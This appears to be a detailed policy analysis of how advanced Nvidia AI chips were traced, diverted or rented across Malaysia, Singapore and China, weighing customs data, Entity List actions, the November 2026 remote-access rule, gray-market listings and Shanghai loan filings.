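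The two counts may have been made on different dates. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, in November 2025 alone, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. If the 136,000 figure includes these chips and Nvidia made its count before they arrived, they explain 35 percent of the gap and leave about 32,500 chips missing. If Bloomberg found them only after publishing that figure, total imports exceed 153,000 and the gap may be larger than it first appeared. An auditor therefore has to choose one date for both the sales record and the inventory before comparing them.

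Some chips may have been in storage. US personnel found Megaspeed's orders still in boxes at Sedenak Tech Park, a data center site in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. New hardware often waits for power and cooling, so a count of installed servers would not include it. It is unclear whether Nvidia counted the boxes. Storage becomes a weaker explanation over time, because a company loses money while expensive chips sit unused. An inspector would also need to open the boxes, since Company-1 allegedly kept replicas in its warehouses.

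Resale could account for other missing servers. Nvidia cataloged hardware that Megaspeed owned, so a server that Megaspeed imported and then sold to another Malaysian operator, or imported on someone else's behalf, would appear in the import count but not in Nvidia's. It can also be hard to tell which companies belong to Megaspeed. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, cites Megaspeed as an example of opaque corporate ownership, and MSFusion, a Malaysian company that the US government treats as a Megaspeed affiliate, denies any equity link.

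Counting errors and broken chips are less likely to explain the gap. Customs records may list servers, as the first Indonesian entry did, so Bloomberg presumably had to estimate how many GPUs some of them held. But the import figure would have to be nearly 60 percent too high for miscounting alone to explain the gap. Broken chips would explain even less. At the failure rate of about 5 percent a year that CNAS assumed, a fleet of 136,000 chips would lose fewer than 7,000 in a year, and many of Megaspeed's were less than a year old.

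The remaining explanation is diversion, which could account for a gap of any size. The main argument against it is that Megaspeed had a profitable and apparently lawful use for its chips where they were. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a commentary by lawyers, asks why anyone would smuggle chips into China when they could rent out the computing power from a neighboring country, though it adds that some chips probably were diverted. The argument has force, but a Chinese buyer may still prefer to possess the hardware because a foreign government can cut off a rental. Timing and storage probably explain part of the gap, but no public evidence shows whether they explain all of it.

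### What the companies say

An Nvidia spokesperson said Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that reposted an account of Bloomberg's findings. The spokesperson added that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China, had no Chinese shareholders and offered a permitted service. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has said there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left the country, but his trade ministry is still investigating whether the company's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, re-exported any of it.

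Nvidia's statement offers limited reassurance because its sales figures may be incomplete. Freedom Bunker cites a Bloomberg report that the Megaspeed sales Nvidia disclosed to the US government were about 50,000 chips short. These may or may not be the same 50,000 chips. If they are, Nvidia disclosed sales of about 86,000 chips and also found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. An inspector who had only Nvidia's sales list would then have found every chip on it and reported that nothing was missing, and the customs records would be the only evidence of the other chips.

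Nvidia's list could be incomplete even if the company hid nothing. Megaspeed also bought servers from Aivres, a Californian manufacturer with ownership ties to the Chinese server maker Inspur, and Nvidia may have recorded only Aivres as the buyer. Chips reached Megaspeed in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Shilov, who covers chips for Tom's Hardware, also writes that Megaspeed stopped buying Nvidia hardware by mid-2025 and abandoned plans for another $3.2 billion worth. The November imports may have come from earlier orders or from another seller, such as Aivres.

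Megaspeed could settle much of this by publishing a list of its hardware. On November 12, 2026, it said it had hired a US law firm to take a full inventory of its GPUs and assess its compliance with export rules. It did not say how many GPUs it owned, which models they were or what BIS had examined during its visits. It had apparently announced no result by early December.

Bloomberg traced Blackwell hardware to a Shanghai site in November 2026 but had no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted chips there, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026).

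### The Entity List

On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its list of organizations that may receive controlled US goods only with a license. The other six included Speedmatrix, MSFusion, Megaspeed's owner Swiftdata, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. BIS cited a significant risk that the companies were, or could become, involved in diverting advanced chips, which is a much lower standard than proof. The listing described no specific violation by Apex, as the Chinese state newspaper Global Times notes in *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

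Alibaba called the listing erroneous. The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* quotes the company as saying Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions."

Sellers now need a license to supply Megaspeed with goods covered by US export rules, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argues that this will have almost no effect because BIS left out Footnote 4, a provision that extends a listing to foreign-made goods that rely on US technology. Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* convincingly replies that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so the omission mainly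 lets Megaspeed buy weaker foreign-made chips and some networking equipment.

The listing may also make the chips Megaspeed already has harder to track. Malaysia's trade ministry said it would advise data centers not to provide space or services to the seven companies, and the data center business of the investment firm Bain Capital has removed Megaspeed as a tenant. If other landlords do the same, tens of thousands of chips will have to move or change owners, and the records of their location will go out of date.

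### Chips that stay abroad

Whatever happened to the 50,000 chips, Megaspeed rented much of its computing power to Alibaba, reportedly including hardware in Johor. Alibaba could use this hardware from China while the records of where it was and who held it remained accurate.

Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary, signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024. That June, it prepaid up to nearly $474 million, within days of Megaspeed's first recorded imports. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the payment served as a deposit, since neoclouds usually wait for a guaranteed customer before buying chips. In return, Speedmatrix pledged assets, including computer equipment, as security. Apex eventually paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed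 linked to Nvidia scandal*.

Reuters later reviewed 110 internal contract approvals at Megaspeed from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. AsiaOne carried the Reuters report as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), with the total in Singapore dollars. The records do not show any hardware reaching China or identify who finally used the computing power. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), the total adds up contracts, deposits, loans and related transactions, including about $300 million in cloud service agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. It therefore does not imply that Megaspeed had three times as many chips as the customs data suggest.

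Two of the entries do give some idea of scale: a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex for 615 computing systems, and a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems. Both work out to about $3.45 million per system, far too much for an eight-chip server. The GB300s that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 cost about $45,000 each, so 72 of them, the number in Nvidia's largest standard rack, would cost about $3.2 million. The systems were therefore probably 72-chip racks, in which case the deposit would have covered roughly 44,000 chips. Since the deposit per system is nearly the same as the price per system, Alibaba's subsidiary seems to have advanced the full cost of hardware that Megaspeed would own.

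Megaspeed was the chips' holder on paper, but a Chinese company had apparently paid for them, could use them and, at least under the 2024 agreement, had a claim on some equipment if Megaspeed failed to deliver. A register with one field for the owner would not record the Chinese company's role.

The practical limits on renting chips abroad mostly involve moving data. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with training data on hard drives and used rented Nvidia chips there. Flying a very large dataset can be quicker than sending it over a network, and the finished model is much smaller and easier to bring home. Customs checks for smuggled chips would not have caught this, because the engineers were carrying only hard drives.

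King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100e of computing power. The lower figure comes from press reports of particular rentals, and King thinks the true amount is probably near it if those reports are accurate. For the upper figure, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 through 2025 and subtracts chips sold to China, chips held by companies that do not rent them out, and chips that American AI laboratories use. The remaining 9 million or so is the most that Chinese companies could have rented, and there is no evidence that they rented close to that much.

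Even the lower figure is more than twice Epoch AI's total of almost 300,000 H100e for known cases of diverted or missing chips. The comparison is a little unfair because some of the rentals King counts may not have started yet and the smuggling total leaves out undiscovered cases. Still, a perfect record of every chip's location could miss rented computing power at least equal to that of all publicly known smuggled chips. King is not aware of any cloud provider that shares its figures publicly or with the US government.

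### Why renting was generally legal

Export controls apply to the movement of goods, software and technology. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything to the user, because it did not ship or transmit any of these. Although Alibaba could not buy a B200, it could pay Megaspeed to run a program on one in Malaysia.

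The October 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers abroad applied to chips "for an entity" of that kind, but it was not explicit about whether this included Chinese customers who only rented the chips. Companies generally assumed that renters were not covered, and data centers for Chinese customers spread across Southeast Asia.

BIS now disagrees with that reading. In the preamble to its November 2026 rule, it says the phrase always covered chips for which a Chinese company was the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it used more than half of the data center's computing capacity. Holland & Knight reports that BIS advises companies in violation to disclose this voluntarily. If the agency is right, some past rentals that everyone treated as lawful involved illegal exports. BIS's position is weak, at least on fair warning, because its own published advice pointed the other way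 and it had asked Congress for a new law on remote access. Whether Megaspeed's rentals involved illegal exports could depend on what share of each data center Alibaba used, which is not publicly known.

### The rule of November 2026

The new rule, in force since November 19, regulates rentals directly. Exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know that it provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

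Total processing performance, or TPP, is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800
12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

This agrees with TechCrunch's figure of about 750 chips, as The Vanguard USA reports, or about 95 servers of eight chips each. Five 72-chip Blackwell racks would be over the limit, so if the 615 systems in the Apex deposit were such racks, they would exceed it more than a hundred times over. The threshold is also low compared with the thousands or tens of thousands of chips that CNAS thought a leading model needed in 2023.

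An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing its chips among connected buildings, because the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that operate as a single pool. But ten unconnected sites could apparently each rent 700 H100s to Chinese companies without reaching the threshold. Those 7,000 chips would be useful for running finished models but much less useful for a single large training run, in which chips have to exchange data constantly.

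The rule also covers indirect access. An exporter may need a license if it has reason to know that a data center's customer, in Singapore for instance, is training models for a Chinese company. The requirement can also apply to chips already in place. A data center that installs chips for a local bank and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold needs permission for the change, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licenses. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, if the parties report it.

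A separate part of the rule requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, all of which BIS says carry a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." Among the five, Indonesia has no dedicated export control system, and Thailand has not fully put its own into effect, a researcher says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. The license requirement excludes US-owned companies, so Google could equip a data center in Johor without a license, as long as the shipments are reported, while a Malaysian competitor would need one.

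That exclusion applies to the country requirement. Holland & Knight describe the limit on rentals as worldwide, so it should also apply to American cloud providers. Large American cloud companies hold about 80 percent of the world's advanced AI computing power, according to King's figures. If they could rent to Chinese customers without limit, the restrictions on Megaspeed and its competitors would cover only a small part of the market.

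The most useful change for tracking is that exporters must now obtain information about the data center's checks on its customers, including whether companies or people in the listed countries own or control them. If the data center will not provide it, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the restricted use, according to Holland & Knight. Nvidia resisted a similar requirement in January 2026, when officials drafting license terms for H200 sales to China wanted sellers to identify cloud customers before shipping. Its general counsel called the requirement a deal-killer, according to a Semafor report that Freedom Bunker recounts.

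The resulting records will still be scattered among exporters and data centers, and they will be only as accurate as the customers' answers. The companies that lied about end users when buying servers could do the same when renting them.

The rule could also increase smuggling. Before it, a Chinese company that needed 5,000 H100s could legally rent them in Malaysia. Its supplier now needs a license, and if BIS refuses, smuggled chips become more attractive. It is too early to tell how many companies will buy them, but Freedom Bunker reports that data centers across Asia are already trying to sell excess capacity to American customers and that rental prices have fallen sharply.

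## Sellers and servers found inside China

Smuggled chips are often resold after they reach China. Reselling controlled chips is not illegal there, as Epoch AI notes, so dealers can advertise fairly openly. This open resale outside the maker's authorized channels is called the gray market. It lets reporters look for smuggled hardware in China without knowing which front company it came through, though most of what they learn comes from people trying to make a sale.

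### The dealers of 2024

In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that more than 70 distributors were advertising restricted Nvidia chips online. Its reporters contacted 25 of them. According to a summary by Semafor, buyers could usually get chips within weeks, and some sellers offered whole servers, with eight high-end chips, for about $300,000. The reporters could see the advertisements and asking prices, but for the supply they relied mostly on what the dealers told them. Many dealers claimed to have dozens of chips a month. Semafor describes the quantities as too small for a technology giant but enough for a startup or a small research institute.

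The Journal also found a Chinese student who received $600 for carrying six chips through Singapore customs. His account is better evidence than an advertisement because he made the trip himself, but it covers only those six chips.

In August, a New York Times reporter found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and interviewed 11 of the sellers. One said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000 chips, worth $103 million. C4ADS, which worked with the newspaper, identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips, so at least some of the demand was real. The two newspapers' counts of sellers can't be added together, because they were published within weeks of each other and probably included many of the same dealers.

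The largest orders came from brokers. The Information, a technology news site, reported that month that a broker calling himself William was arranging a $120 million order of servers, containing 2,400 H100s, for a Chinese electrical appliance maker. The order was reportedly so big that Nvidia had to send staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. If so, Nvidia could confirm at least the visit. Epoch AI lists another broker, "Mike", with 4,800 chips at a resale price of up to $230 million.

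These three large orders work out to between $48,000 and $51,500 per chip, about twice the $25,000 that Epoch AI seems to assume for an H100 bought through normal channels. (The Journal's $300,000 servers come to $37,500 per chip.) The similar prices in the three orders suggest that the sellers were quoting a real market rate, but they are weaker evidence that the deals took place, because a dealer who made up an order would presumably use the same rate.

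### One server, several listings

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) reports that a search of three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings within China for controlled chips, many with photographs. Where sellers said how much stock they had, the average was about 1,200 GPUs for a server listing and 400 for a listing of separate cards. From this, CNAS estimated that around 100,000 H100s were for sale as of December 2024, but it called the data "patchy and likely unreliable."

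The researchers saw listings and pictures. A photograph shows that a server exists somewhere, but a seller can copy the photograph from another seller, and the stock figures are the sellers' own claims. The total also seems to require an assumption about listings that gave no figure. If all 132 had the average stock, they would hold between 53,000 chips, if all were selling cards, and 158,000, if all were selling servers, and 100,000 is near the middle of that range. The founder of a Chinese startup told the Financial Times in 2024 that the country had more than 100,000 H100s, but this does little to confirm the CNAS figure, because he was guessing at all the H100s in China, including those already in use, and CNAS was counting those on sale.

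A more serious problem is that several listings may describe the same chips. Most of the sellers whom journalists interviewed said they worked with multiple distributors. Suppose an importer has 100 servers, or 800 chips, and advertises them, and three distributors who hope to sell them on commission do the same. Anyone who adds up the listings will count

4 × 800 = 3,200 chips,

four times the real number. A dealer may even advertise servers he doesn't have, expecting to find some once a customer pays a deposit.

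Listings can also make the trade look too small. A dealer who sells 200 chips each month and then restocks will list 200 on the day of the search but sell 2,400 in a year. An order like William's, which a broker arranges privately for one customer, may never appear on a marketplace. Because listings can either overstate or understate the trade, it is hard to say whether 100,000 is too high or too low. The same uncertainty affects later models that multiply the number of sellers by an assumed volume for each.

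### A billion dollars in three months

The Financial Times had better evidence in July 2025. Its reporters drew on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. They concluded that more than $1 billion in Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the United States restricted the H20. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) reports that several distributors began selling B200s in May to companies that supply data centers for Chinese AI groups.

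A contract is stronger evidence than an advertisement because it names a buyer, a quantity and a price, but it doesn't prove that the chips were delivered. The $1 billion is the newspaper's estimate from the contracts it reviewed. One seller, Gate of the Era in Anhui province, accounted for nearly $400 million of that. Notebookcheck reports that this company charged about 50 percent more than American prices. Other sellers promoted their chips on TikTok and RedNote, a Chinese social media app, and offered testing and after-sales support, according to DIGITIMES's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*.

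Secondhand reports differ on what the billion dollars bought. Notebookcheck says it was all B200s, while Engadget says only that the products included B200s. Epoch AI assumes that 55 percent of the chips were B200s and estimates a total of about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100 equivalents.

Adding up contracts can also count the same server twice. If a distributor sells a server to a data center supplier for $400,000 and the supplier resells it for $450,000, the two contracts total $850,000 for one server. The Financial Times total could include such pairs if the reporters saw contracts from more than one stage of the supply chain.

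The same chips may also turn up in a court case. Company-1's alleged surge of shipments to China came in the same spring, just when the distributors were starting to sell B200s. Epoch AI notes that Super Micro's products were popular on the black market, particularly at Gate of the Era, though dealers also sold Dell and Asus machines. Adding its figures for the two sources gives

141,000 + 44,000 = 185,000 H100e.

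If every chip in the Financial Times account had come through Company-1, the right total would be 141,000. Matching the serial numbers of chips leaving the normal supply chain with those of chips on sale in China would show whether the same chips were counted twice. Without those serial numbers, Epoch AI sensibly lists the two groups in separate tables and does not add them. Its total of almost 300,000 H100e seems to come from the first table alone, so it probably doesn't count these chips twice.

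### The rack in Shanghai

Until late 2026, reports on the gray market mostly covered quantities, and readers could not trace a single machine back to its sale. That changed with a Bloomberg investigation, which The Straits Times published as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The site is a Shanghai data center called the Yangtze River Delta Project. Huang, who founded Megaspeed, has ties to companies that invested in it.

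A company named Shanghai Shuoyao had offered hardware at the site as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million, from Shanghai Innovation Bank. The documents, which reached Chinese regulators in November 2026, included a serial number. Bloomberg looked it up in a public warranty database and found that the product came from the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte and had a model name matching Gigabyte's GB300 NVL72. This rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, stands about two meters tall and often weighs more than 1,500 kilograms. Shipping one to China without an American license has never been legal.

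Bloomberg then asked Gigabyte who had bought the rack and when, but Gigabyte refused to answer, citing company policy. On November 30, three days after the story appeared, its spokesman Vincent Liu told a press conference that the company had traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. He did not name the customer. He said the equipment should not have been in Shanghai and that Gigabyte did not know how it got there.

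The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* reports that Gigabyte sent the rack as a sample unit and says it took the usual precautions before the sale. Gigabyte says it had the customer sign an agreement not to divert the equipment and obtained the necessary export permits. A seller has less reason to investigate a small order like a sample than an order for hundreds of servers. Gigabyte believes it later sent the same customer more equipment in small quantities. It has asked the customer for an explanation and says it will stop supplying the firm if it finds a breach.

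Gigabyte's sales record could therefore connect a serial number to a buyer and a date. But once the rack left Malaysia, the record was out of date for up to a year, and nothing in it showed that the rack had moved. It was useful only after somebody had found the rack by other means.

Malaysia's government was no better informed. Officials now acknowledge that, even with its permit rule, the country has no specific law to stop the physical re-export of chips. The trade minister has asked Nvidia to identify its Malaysian buyers and share its background checks on them, which suggests that his ministry did not already have a reliable list.

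Even finding the rack took some luck, because the borrower happened to need a loan, the documents included a serial number, and the maker had a warranty database that anyone could search. Another company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, listed 32 servers with H200s. Their model names began with a Gigabyte prefix, but the documents gave no serial numbers, so Bloomberg could not trace them in the same way.

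A shipping record may show how some of the hardware arrived. In May 2025 Shanghai Kezhan received goods worth $11 million by air from Malaysia. The paperwork described them as "storage chassis" but gave the product code for computing servers. Each unit cost $264,108, far too much for a storage chassis but about right for a server with Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. The shipment cannot have included the GB300 rack, which Gigabyte supplied months later.

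The evidence that the rack is in Shanghai is very strong, but it consists of documents, and a borrower could in principle copy a serial number from a rack elsewhere and pledge equipment it never had. Gigabyte's reply confirms that the number is genuine and that the rack went to Malaysia, but not that the rack is now in Shanghai. Still, a bank lending about $14 million has good reason to check the collateral. At the price Megaspeed paid for GB300s in November 2025, one rack would cost about $3.2 million, so Shanghai Shuoyao probably pledged other equipment as well.

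### The loan records

Two days before the Bloomberg story, Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) described a larger set of filings from a Chinese central-bank registry, which lists equipment that companies use to secure loans and leases. It reported that the filings list up to 764 servers and computing modules. Much of the equipment was at the same Shanghai data center. Together, the filings and Bloomberg's findings show the following.

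| Company | Hardware in the filings | Financing | What is known about the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Shuoyao | A GB300 NVL72 rack | 96 million yuan loan | Serial number leads to a Malaysian buyer |
| Shanghai Kezhan | A GB200 server | 90 million yuan from a state-owned leasing firm | Blackwell, from a written description |
| Shanghai Kezhan | 32 servers | Not reported | H200s, without serial numbers |
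| Shanghai Longjie | Super Micro and Dell servers | 200 million yuan loan | Hopper generation; unclear whether licensed |
| Century Litong | Up to 512 servers | Leases on equipment declared at 1.42 billion yuan | Model not reported |
| Wuhu Century Longteng | 252 computing modules | $70 million loan | Location not disclosed |

Reuters says its records do not establish that the servers contained prohibited chips, or when and how they entered China. But one of the Century Litong leases was probably for servers with H100s or closely related chips. It describes 128 servers with 1,024 chips and a computing power of "989 PFLOPs", or 989 quadrillion operations per second. That is about 966 trillion per chip, close to the H100's rate on 16-bit numbers, which is half its 8-bit rate of 1,979 trillion.

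The H800, one of the versions with slower links that Nvidia made for China, matched the H100 on this measure, and Nvidia could legally sell it there until late 2023. The leases date from May to December 2024, but a company can lease out or borrow against servers it has owned for years. Some or all of the 512 servers could therefore have entered China lawfully.

China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers to Alice Huang-Connected* (2026) notes that the $270 million covers property under financing arrangements and need not represent new spending or separate purchases. The total also appears to combine a declared value with a loan amount. The 512 leased servers had a declared value of about $200 million, and the remaining $70 million matches the loan on the 252 modules, which may be worth more.

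There may also be duplicates. Besides the lease just described, Reuters reports another transaction for 128 servers, worth $57 million, which an arm of the state-backed defense company AVIC financed. The servers in the first lease had a value of up to $450,000 each, and

128 × $450,000 = $57.6 million.

Reuters treats the transactions as separate, and a company that buys servers in batches of 128 could easily have two such leases. But the transactions would look much the same if the company had refinanced a single batch.

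The filings can also understate what is at a site, because they omit companies that pay cash. A separate inventory for the Shanghai data center lists more than 10,000 Nvidia ConnectX-7 cards, which connect servers to one another. Eight-GPU servers of this kind commonly have one card per GPU, so 10,000 cards would be enough for about 1,250 servers, more than twice the number in the leases. Some of the cards may be spares or belong to other machines. Local media say the site is meant to hold as many as 800,000 servers, and the smuggled hardware identified so far would fill a tiny part of that space. Bloomberg reports that Huawei's chips could hardly deliver the planned computing power on the planned electricity supply.

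The filings are valuable for tracking because a borrower may give a bank details that it would never give an export official. A lender wants to know exactly which machines it can seize and where they are. Some lenders, including ones with government ties, evidently knew that restricted hardware was entering China. Now that the press has covered the filings, borrowers may leave out the serial numbers.

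### Too heavy to smuggle

Nvidia long argued that smuggling on this scale was impractical. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Fortune. He explained that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons. Tom's Hardware also quoted him as saying that such systems are "fairly easy to keep track of."

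Evidence of diversion was already public. Singapore had charged three men in its server fraud case that February, and the newspaper reports had appeared months earlier, in 2024. Prosecutors later alleged that large numbers of Company-1's servers were entering China in those same weeks.

A GB300 rack weighs too much for a smuggler to carry it through customs in a suitcase, as the student did with his six chips. But companies send heavy machinery by air and sea every day, and a smuggler with false papers can use the same freight services. At least one rack apparently reached Shanghai. Most of the known cases involve eight-chip servers, which are much easier to move than a 72-chip rack.

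Weight and cost do make a system harder to hide after it arrives. A large rack needs a freight company, a building with enough power and cooling, and, in this case, a bank loan, each of which can leave a record. The student's six chips probably left no such records. This supports Huang's point that big systems are easier to track, provided that someone is looking and can read the records.

Nvidia also argues that smuggled systems won't work well for long. After the Florida arrests in November 2025, its spokesman John Rizzo said that the company provides no "support or repairs for restricted products", as Maruccia reports. In June 2026, Huang told shareholders that a data center built from smuggled products was a dead end, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026). He said that advanced data centers need trusted hardware, software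 and networking, and continuing support.

A buyer without Nvidia's support has higher costs. At the 5 percent annual failure rate that CNAS assumed, a cluster of 1,000 chips would lose about 50 a year, and the owner would have to find replacements on the gray market or take parts from other machines. Running thousands of chips as one system is also harder than running a few servers, so the lack of support should matter most for the largest training runs.

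But buyers have behaved as though they can live with these drawbacks. Chinese dealers offer their own testing and after-sales service, and Shanghai Shuoyao advertised for engineers to work on H100s and H200s. A bank accepted a smuggled rack as security, which suggests it didn't expect the rack to become useless soon. By June 2026 a server with B300s cost about $1 million in China, nearly double the American list price. The Next Web attributes this to the crackdown on smuggling. Customers who pay that much must expect the machines to work.

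Chinese companies also have few good alternatives to Nvidia chips. Of 22 notable AI models developed exclusively in China by 2025 whose hardware is known, CNAS found that only two were trained on Chinese chips. This shows why a Chinese company might prefer an unsupported Nvidia server to a supported Huawei one. It isn't evidence of smuggling, because the other models may have used Nvidia chips that were legal at the time.

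Lack of support makes smuggled computing power more expensive and probably less reliable, and may limit the size of a smuggled cluster. It does not stop the trade or affect whether anyone knows where the chips are.

Huang has since dropped the claim that there is no diversion. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, though he insisted that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted its technology. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, saying the chips went missing "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer."

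This describes the Shanghai case much better than his 2025 remark that the systems were easy to track. Gigabyte, which builds its racks with Nvidia's chips, sold this one to the Malaysian firm, and no public record shows who took it after that.

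## Customs and procurement records

The Shanghai rack crossed at least one border after leaving its Malaysian buyer, and customs usually has a record of goods that cross a border, even if the record is false. Governments publish totals from these records by country, month and type of product, so anyone can search them for chip flows that no prosecutor or reporter has found. But some of the figures most often cited as signs of smuggling can't show whether chips left a country.

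### Where Nvidia sends the bill

Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue has reached 22 percent, although only about 1 percent of the chips operate there. This is because Nvidia reports revenue by the customer's billing address rather than the place of delivery, as ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, points out.

Suppose a cloud company has its purchasing office in Singapore and its data center in Johor. It buys 8,000 Nvidia chips, which a manufacturer builds into servers in Taiwan and ships straight to Malaysia. Nvidia books a sale to Singapore. Taiwan's customs office records an export to Malaysia, and Malaysia's customs office records an import from Taiwan. Singapore's customs office records nothing, because the servers never went there.

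If the company secretly sends half of the servers on to China, the revenue from Singapore stays the same, so that revenue is not evidence for or against diversion.

Nvidia's revenue figure for Singapore is even less closely tied to geography. The company booked $104 billion through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72 percent more than a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, which carries a Financial Times story. The figure covers all sales recorded by that subsidiary, including some revenue from Taiwan and China.

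### The surge from Taiwan to Malaysia

Export statistics are more useful because they record the movement of goods. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, 366 percent more than in March 2024. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives a higher figure for April and a total of $6.45 billion for the first four months of the year. These numbers are third-hand, since TrendForce took them from a Taiwanese news site, which had taken them from a post on X about official data.

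TrendForce calls the goods GPUs, but the official categories are probably broader. Customs offices classify goods by numerical codes, and the public Taiwanese data that Tom's Hardware used give only the broad heading 8471, which covers laptops and tablets as well as AI servers. Laptops are unlikely to explain such a sudden increase, but any figure for AI servers' share of the total is a guess.

Even if all the imports were AI servers, the import figure would show only that the servers were shipped to Malaysia, which had its own use for them. The country attracted over $25 billion of data center investment in 18 months, or about $1.4 billion a month, according to The Decoder's *US aims to stop Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Imports were about $1.6 billion a month in early 2025. The investment also had to pay for land, buildings and power, so the two figures match less closely than they seem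 to, but Malaysia was plainly building enough to absorb a lot of servers. Megaspeed alone was buying billions of dollars' worth in the region. Honest buyers also had a reason to hurry, since the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on May 15.

American officials were suspicious enough to ask Malaysia to monitor every shipment of high-end Nvidia chips. The surge in imports was a good reason to investigate, but it is almost as weak evidence of diversion as the Singapore revenue, because import records show only arrivals. Malaysia's records would also miss the largest alleged diversion of that spring, since Company-1 was reportedly in Thailand.

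### Both sides of the border

An analyst can check whether servers left Malaysia for China by comparing the two countries' records of the same trade, a method called mirror statistics. If both countries recorded everything in the same way, Malaysia's exports to China would equal China's imports from Malaysia.

A shipment from the Earthmade case illustrates how smuggling could make two countries' trade records disagree. According to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, the indictment describes 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million, that went to Kuala Lumpur and then to a buyer based in China. If the exporter in Kuala Lumpur declared them as electrical parts and the importer in China declared them as servers, China's statistics would include about $7.6 million of server imports with no matching server exports from Malaysia.

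Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* series includes an analysis from September 2026 that applies this method to the whole trade. For 2024 and 2025 together, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, and Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is

$3.8 billion − $0.6 billion = $3.2 billion.

Smugglers would have good reason to lie only when the chips leave Malaysia. That is the risky step, because American law prohibits the diversion and Malaysia has required a permit since July 2025. Buying the chips is not illegal in China. The Chinese government discourages purchases of American AI chips, but officials often ignore gray-market imports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. An importer who declares servers accurately also gets paperwork to show a bank. The "storage chassis" that Shanghai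 Kezhan received from Malaysia partly fit this pattern, since the paperwork gave the product code for servers.

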